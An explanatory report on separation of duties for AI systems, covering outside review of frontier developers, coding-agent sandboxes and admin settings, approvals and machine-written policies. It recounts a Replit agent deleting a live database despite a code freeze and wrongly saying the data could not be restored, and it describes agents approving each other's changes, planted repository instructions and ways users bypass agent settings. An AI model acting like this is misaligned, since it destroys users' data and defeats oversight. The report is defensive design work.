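Once a quarter, an outside accountant or consultant can compare the policy's history with the refunds paid. The reviewer should get the records directly from the separate log and the payment service, because the developers could leave something out of a report they prepare.

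All four measures fail if the developers can remove them. The finance manager could hold the administrator login for the release system and the log account in a sealed envelope or a password manager. Developers would then have to ask the finance manager before shortening the delay or stopping the emails. The finance manager could misuse that login, but every change would appear in the developers' own copy of the policy, so each side could check the other.

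### When the company is the single controller

A frontier developer, a company that builds the most advanced AI models, faces the same problem on a larger scale. Its staff train the model, design the safeguards and judge whether those safeguards are good enough. The company can give these jobs to different people, but they all answer to the same executives.

Anthropic has separated the writing of its risk assessments from their review. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) lists four authors and two other people who reviewed it internally. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote an independent review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on reviewing models before internal use and on reviewing code changes. It also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the assessment.

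Dividing duties within a company can catch some mistakes, but not all of them. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that detects dangerous requests. Dividing duties also can't stop the company's leaders from accepting more risk.

#### Outside review by METR

Outside reviewers have begun to examine several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A later test of OpenAI's internal monitoring found several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

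In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, but they mainly credited the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

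Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions. The reviewers changed only minor wording and some details of method, not their conclusions.

METR had more access for two reviews it published in November, but it couldn't publish everything it learned. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether redactions affected its findings. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. Readers can see METR's main conclusions but can't fully check the reasons for them.

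In its companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A developer that sets a threshold and also decides whether its models have crossed it is in much the same position as one who writes the refund limit and approves the exceptions.

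Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared this to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

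In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. That counts against the suggestion that METR simply approves whatever Anthropic writes. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish criticism but can't make Anthropic change a safeguard or delay a model.

#### Independent audits in Illinois

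An Illinois law enacted in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must check compliance with the law and assess the company's internal controls for compliance. That assessment could cover who can change a safeguard, depending on how auditors interpret the requirement.

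The auditor must have shown expertise in the safety of frontier models, according to Greenberg Traurig. The auditor and the developer also can't have a financial interest in each other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. That ban alone wouldn't rule out the social ties that concern Gyges. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report and send them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

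The law also lets employees raise concerns without going through their managers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates for the employee who raised the concern and quarterly summaries for the company's officers and directors. A safety engineer whose supervisor rejects a warning could use this process to get the warning to the board.

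Developers will still write and revise their own safety frameworks, but they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The public may therefore learn of a looser AI safeguard weeks after it takes effect, whereas the small shop's finance manager hears about a looser refund rule a day beforehand and can cancel it.

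## What changes when AI agents write the code and the policy?

Coding agents write and run software for developers. They complicate separation of duties because one person may be directing both the author and the approver of a change.

A coding agent usually runs with the permissions of the person who started it. Suppose a developer at the retailer asks one to fix a failing test where the refund agent refuses a $620 claim. The quickest fix is to raise the limit in the policy file from 500 to 5,000. If the developer's account can edit that file, the coding agent can make this change, even without an attacker prompting it. The developer could easily miss one changed number among several hundred new lines.

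The coding agent may also be able to edit the files that limit its behaviour, such as the list of commands it can run without asking. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows*, which summarises advice from NVIDIA's security researchers, recommends making these files read-only to the agent, even if the user would approve an edit. Attackers can also exploit these files, because a malicious one in a shared repository reaches every developer who copies the repository.

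### Configuration files the agent can't write

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run shell commands in a sandbox. The sandbox blocks these commands from writing to Claude Code's settings files and to its hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments. A command that could edit those files could give itself more permissions or add a hook that runs outside the sandbox. Developers can't exempt a single file from this protection. They can remove it only by turning off all of the sandbox's file restrictions.

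The protection has several gaps by default. The sandbox is off until someone turns it on, and it covers only shell commands. Claude's file-editing tools follow separate permission rules, and hooks run with the user's full access. If the computer lacks software the sandbox needs, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox. Claude may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, in some modes without asking. An administrator can close most of these gaps with settings that turn the sandbox on, stop Claude Code from starting without it, and block retries outside it.

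The permission rules are more reliable than instructions in a prompt because Claude Code, not the model, enforces them. Anthropic can therefore promise that prompt instructions won't change what the rules allow. However, one mode skips the approval prompts, even for writes to protected files, so a company that relies on those prompts should disable that mode.

### Settings imposed by an administrator

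Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains how an administrator can impose such choices on every developer. These "managed" settings override a developer's own settings and those in a project's files. An administrator can use them to stop Claude Code from reading files that hold passwords, disable the mode that skips prompts, and make Claude Code ignore permission rules that developers add.

How an employer delivers the settings affects how easily users can bypass them. Claude Code can fetch them from Anthropic's servers, where only the employer's Owners can edit them. Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings* describes this as a client-side control, "not a security boundary". On a computer the employer doesn't manage, a user can bypass the settings without administrator rights. Users who run a version of Claude Code that predates the feature, or connect it to another model provider,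 don't receive the settings.

Settings that the employer installs on the computer are stronger because the operating system can stop ordinary users from editing them. A developer with administrator rights can still edit them, but device-management software can limit how long an edit lasts by restoring the official version on a schedule. Neither method applies to other tools, so a developer who finds Claude Code too restrictive could use a different coding agent.

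Companies that manage Claude Code through both server and device settings can weaken their own policy by accident. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy setting and ignores most of what the others contain. Server settings rank above device settings, so a server setting from the platform team that only chooses a default model can displace the security team's restrictions on every laptop without a warning. Claude Code also ignores a badly formatted settings file, although it reports the error. Administrators can tell Claude Code to merge the sources, and its status command lists which sources are in use and which it skipped.

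Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, similarly separates requirements, which users can't override, from administrator defaults, which they can. If a company sets a safe sandbox mode only as a default, users can change it. OpenAI's sample requirements let users choose between a read-only sandbox and one that allows writing to the project's files, but don't let them turn the sandbox off. *Codex CLI Enterprise Admin Setup* (Vaughan, 2026) lists three places where Codex looks for requirements: the company's online account, then macOS device management, then a file in a system folder. A user with administrator rights can edit that file.

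GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on remote machines, so administrator rights on a laptop matter much less. The repository's administrators are the ones who need watching.

| Coding agent | What the company can impose | Who could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Permission rules, the sandbox, and a ban on skipping prompts | A local administrator, or any user if the settings come only from the server and the employer doesn't manage the computer |
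| Codex | Permitted sandbox modes and approval settings | A local administrator, if the requirements are in the system file |
| Copilot cloud agent | Branch rules, required reviews and limits on automated jobs | Administrators of the repository or organisation |

The retailer can test its settings by asking the coding agent, on an ordinary developer's laptop, to add a harmless line to the agent's own configuration file. It should repeat the test after each update. It should also run the test in any cloud service where developers use the agent, because Anthropic's cloud sessions don't read settings installed on a laptop.

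### Separate credentials and no right to release

Settings on a laptop can't protect the refund policy if the coding agent has a login that can change it. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety*, a framework for controlling coding agents, advises giving each connection to an outside tool its own limited credential instead of the developer's. If the retailer's coding agent has no permission to update policies or gateways, it can edit a copy of the refund policy but can't publish it.

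OpenAI recommends credentials that expire quickly and cover only the current task. It also notes that stopping an agent doesn't cancel credentials it has already obtained, so the security team has to revoke them separately.

In OpenAI's example, a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a private repository that contains planted instructions to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The agent may inspect code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, a proposed change that others can review. It can't merge the change into the main code or release it, so even if the agent follows the planted instructions, the bad change remains a proposal.

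According to GitHub, its Copilot agent can push code to only one branch and can't approve or merge a pull request. Only people with write access to the repository can assign it work. Copilot signs its changes, lists the person who requested them as co-author, and links to the session record. An auditor can therefore trace a change to both the agent and a person.

Automated jobs need similar care because they may have access to passwords that the agent lacks. By default, they run on Copilot's changes only after someone with write access approves. Repository administrators can remove that step, and GitHub warns that unreviewed code could then gain write access to the repository. GitHub also advises companies to require a specific team's approval for edits to Copilot's configuration files, using the same repository protections that guard the refund policy.

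### The database Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database. The customer, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin, was using the agent to build an application and had told it to freeze the code and change nothing without his permission. The deletion removed records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but Replit's rollback feature worked when he tried it.

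Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and called the deletion unacceptable. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones. Masad also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

Explanations of the deletion differ. Lemkin stressed that the agent had ignored a direct instruction and then misinformed him about the damage. When he questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to a sandbox configuration so broad that the agent could write to production during a development task.

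The deletion required both the agent's disobedience and its excessive access, but the access is much easier to fix reliably. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction in a prompt, which the agent could disregard. If the agent's credential had covered only a development copy, the same mistake would have destroyed test data. A second approver could also have helped, but only if the database had blocked the deletion without their approval.

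### Who may approve an agent's change?

Suppose a developer asks Copilot to raise the refund limit, reads the result and approves it. The repository's record shows one author and one approver, although only one person was involved. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, the requester's approval of a Copilot pull request doesn't count towards the required number, so someone else has to approve it.

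The rule works only in repositories that require approvals, and only if GitHub can identify who asked for the change. If the retailer sets up a separate GitHub account for another company's coding agent, GitHub may treat the agent as an independent author and accept approval from the developer who instructed it. The retailer should test this with a harmless change before relying on the approval requirement.

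#### When the reviewer is also an agent

Copilot can now approve changes as well as write them. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) says that administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards the required number of approvals. The feature is off by default, and repository administrators can restrict it to certain files. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own cloud agent.

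GitHub didn't specify in the announcement whether Copilot's approval counts on a pull request that Copilot wrote. If it does, and the repository requires only one approval, a developer could ask Copilot for a change, get Copilot's approval and merge it without a second person agreeing to it. The retailer can prevent this for its refund policy by leaving the policy's folder off the list of files Copilot may approve.

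The same problem arises with agents from different companies. A developer who controls two agents can tell one to write a change and the other to approve it. The repository counts two accounts, but both act on one person's instructions, so the developer can again approve their own work. Letting two agents approve each other's requests without further instructions is no better, because either can get its own change through by approving the other's in return. For sensitive changes, the retailer should require approval from a person who didn't request the change and can't instruct the agent that wrote it.

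#### Why two sessions of one model are weak reviewers

An agent's review can still be useful as an extra check. AWS recommends running it in a separate session, because a model reviewing work in the session that produced it tends to confirm its earlier reasoning. But two sessions of the same model can share blind spots, so AWS suggests using a different model where practical.

Suppose the retailer's payment tool takes amounts in dollars, but the model assumes it takes cents, as many payment systems do, and writes the $500 limit as 50,000. A new session of the same model may well make the same assumption and approve a $50,000 limit.

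In a hypothetical example, a blind spot shared by author and reviewer triples the number of mistakes that get through review. Suppose the reviewer misses 20 of every 100 mistakes when its errors are independent of the author's. If half the mistakes come from a shared blind spot, the reviewer misses all 50 of those and 20% of the other 50, for a total of 60.

Attackers can exploit the similarity too. Wang and colleagues warn that text capable of manipulating an agent may also manipulate the model that judges its work. If the reviewing session reads the same planted instructions as the session that wrote the code, it may approve the resulting change. A different model is less likely to share the weakness, but it still could, and it can't take responsibility for the retailer's money.

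#### Saving people for the changes that matter

A single coding agent can open dozens of pull requests in an afternoon, according to AWS. That volume makes careless approval more likely. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem with the approval prompts an agent raises while it works. One request to reorganise a login system can produce dozens of them. They compare these prompts to browser security warnings, which users have clicked through without reading more than 90% of the time.

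AWS's framework is meant to reduce the number of decisions that people have to make. Before the agent writes any code, the security team supplies a "steering" document with its standing requirements, such as a ban on passwords in code, and people review a specification of what should change and what must stay the same. After the agent writes the code, scanners check it for passwords, known vulnerabilities and excessive permissions, and stop the release if they find a serious problem. A language model then checks the change against the specification and flags anything outside its scope. People decide on the higher-risk changes after the scans and again before release.

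The steering document is a prompt, so AWS uses it to improve first drafts and relies on the scanners to enforce firm rules. Kiro, AWS's coding agent, reads the document from the project's repository. Version control records edits to the document, but the retailer still needs a required reviewer to block them.

For the refund agent, automated checks could be enough for a low-risk change, such as rewording a polite refusal. A person should review changes to the refund limit, the payment tool or the coding agent's permissions. AWS gives no figures on how many bad changes its framework stops or how much reviewing time it saves, and it sells several of the products in its examples. The framework's division of labour is still sensible, because it uses exact checks for rules a company can state exactly and leaves the rest to human reviewers.

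### Policies that models write

AWS already lets customers describe a rule in English and receive Cedar code in return. Such a translation is convenient for a head of customer service who can't write Cedar, but it adds another possible author to the policy. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, describe a system that translates whole policy documents:

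1. Ordinary code reads the definitions of the agent's tools and produces a schema, which lists the actions and fields that a rule may mention.
2. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, reads the schema, the agent's instructions and the company's written policy, and drafts Cedar rules.
3. Cedar's own software checks the draft for invalid code, fields that aren't in the schema, rules that have no effect and rules that conflict. It sends any errors back to the model, which can try again up to three times.
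4. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the rules match the meaning of the original text. A second pass by the same model checks that judgement.

An external policy engine then enforces the finished rules.

The third step gives definite answers to technical questions. For example, it rejects a rule that uses a field the model invented, such as "customer_mood". But it doesn't show whether a valid rule is the one the company wanted. Suppose the retailer's written policy allows refunds of up to $1,000 for "loyal customers". One draft might apply this to Platinum members, and another to anyone whose account is more than a year old. Both are valid Cedar. The judging model can flag the phrase as ambiguous, but it can't determine which customers the retailer meant, because it has only the same two words to work from.

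#### The test on medical records

Mondl and colleagues tested their system on MedAgentBench, in which agents look up and change electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so they used one that Hong and colleagues had written for it. GPT-5.2 drafted that policy, and Hong's team expanded it to 88 rules and turned 23 of them into code by hand. Mondl and colleagues generated Cedar rules from the full text. They also had Claude Opus 4.7 translate restrictions that were in the code of Hong's tools but not in the written policy.

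They then replayed recorded runs through the policy engine and counted the runs it would have blocked. Some agents had sent plain web requests, some had used tools with defined inputs, and some had used those tools with Hong's handwritten checks. The last column covers only runs in which the agent tried to write to a record.

| Recorded runs | Share of all runs blocked | Runs with a write that were blocked |
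|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks, web requests | 30.3% | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary tasks, defined tools | 57.7% | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary tasks, defined tools and handwritten checks | 55.7% | 85 of 86 |
| Manipulative prompts, web requests | 72.0% | 34 of 34 |
| Manipulative prompts, defined tools | 82.0% | 33 of 33 |
| Manipulative prompts, defined tools and handwritten checks | 85.7% | 32 of 32 |

Mondl and colleagues treat a higher rate as better because it suggests that their rules cover more of the written policy than the 23 handwritten ones do. This is plausible for the manipulative prompts. But across the ordinary tasks, the engine blocked 253 of the 259 runs that included a write, or 97.7%, which is close to the 100% that a policy forbidding all writing would have blocked.

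Two of the most active rules, which fired 416 times each, may explain this. One required the agent to restate the patient's identity before a write, and the other required confirmation. If the recorded runs had no step for anyone to confirm a change, the second rule would block every write, even appropriate ones. The same rule might work well in a hospital where staff did confirm changes. The replay can't test this because it couldn't let the agent ask for confirmation and continue.

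With the defined tools, the policy also blocked 94 of the 216 ordinary runs in which agents only read records, although the paper describes such runs as impossible to block. With plain web requests, the policy's block rate was lower than the rate of unsafe runs that Hong's team found, at 30.3% against 39.0% for ordinary tasks and 72.0% against 78.0% for manipulative ones. The paper nevertheless describes its block rate as consistently higher.

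Mondl and colleagues acknowledge that they measured coverage, not whether agents could still do their work. They also warn that developers may disable a policy that is too strict. Their test therefore shows that a model can turn a long document into executable rules, but provides little evidence that the rules are right.

Generated policies can also leave out necessary rules. Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec, another system in which a model writes rules for agents, produced only 70.96% of the necessary constraints. As with missing facts, users won't complain about missing rules. The risk is greater if the engine allows whatever the rules don't forbid. The policy set that Mondl and colleagues tested seems to work this way, since it includes a rule named "default_allow". The retailer would do better to keep Cedar's usual default of refusing whatever the rules don't permit, because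 someone will report a refusal caused by a forgotten permission.

#### Who should approve a generated policy

The policy owner should approve machine-written rules, just as they would approve a developer's. Neither the person who asked the model for the rules nor another session of the model should approve them. Mondl and colleagues chose Cedar partly because security engineers can read and audit it, but engineers can't learn from the rules alone what the head of customer service meant by "loyal".

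Before seeing any code, that manager should settle such questions with examples like a Platinum customer who joined last week and a ten-year customer with no special status. The release system can test the generated rules against these examples, and Cedar Analysis can show whether a later draft permits more than the last one. The retailer should then run the policy in log-only mode on real requests, which would quickly show if it would block nearly every change the agent tries to make.

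Reviewing rules also takes much longer than generating them. At 20 minutes a rule, a person would need about 29 hours to review a policy of 88 rules. If the retailer can't spare that time, it should generate fewer rules and start with the ones that let money leave the company.
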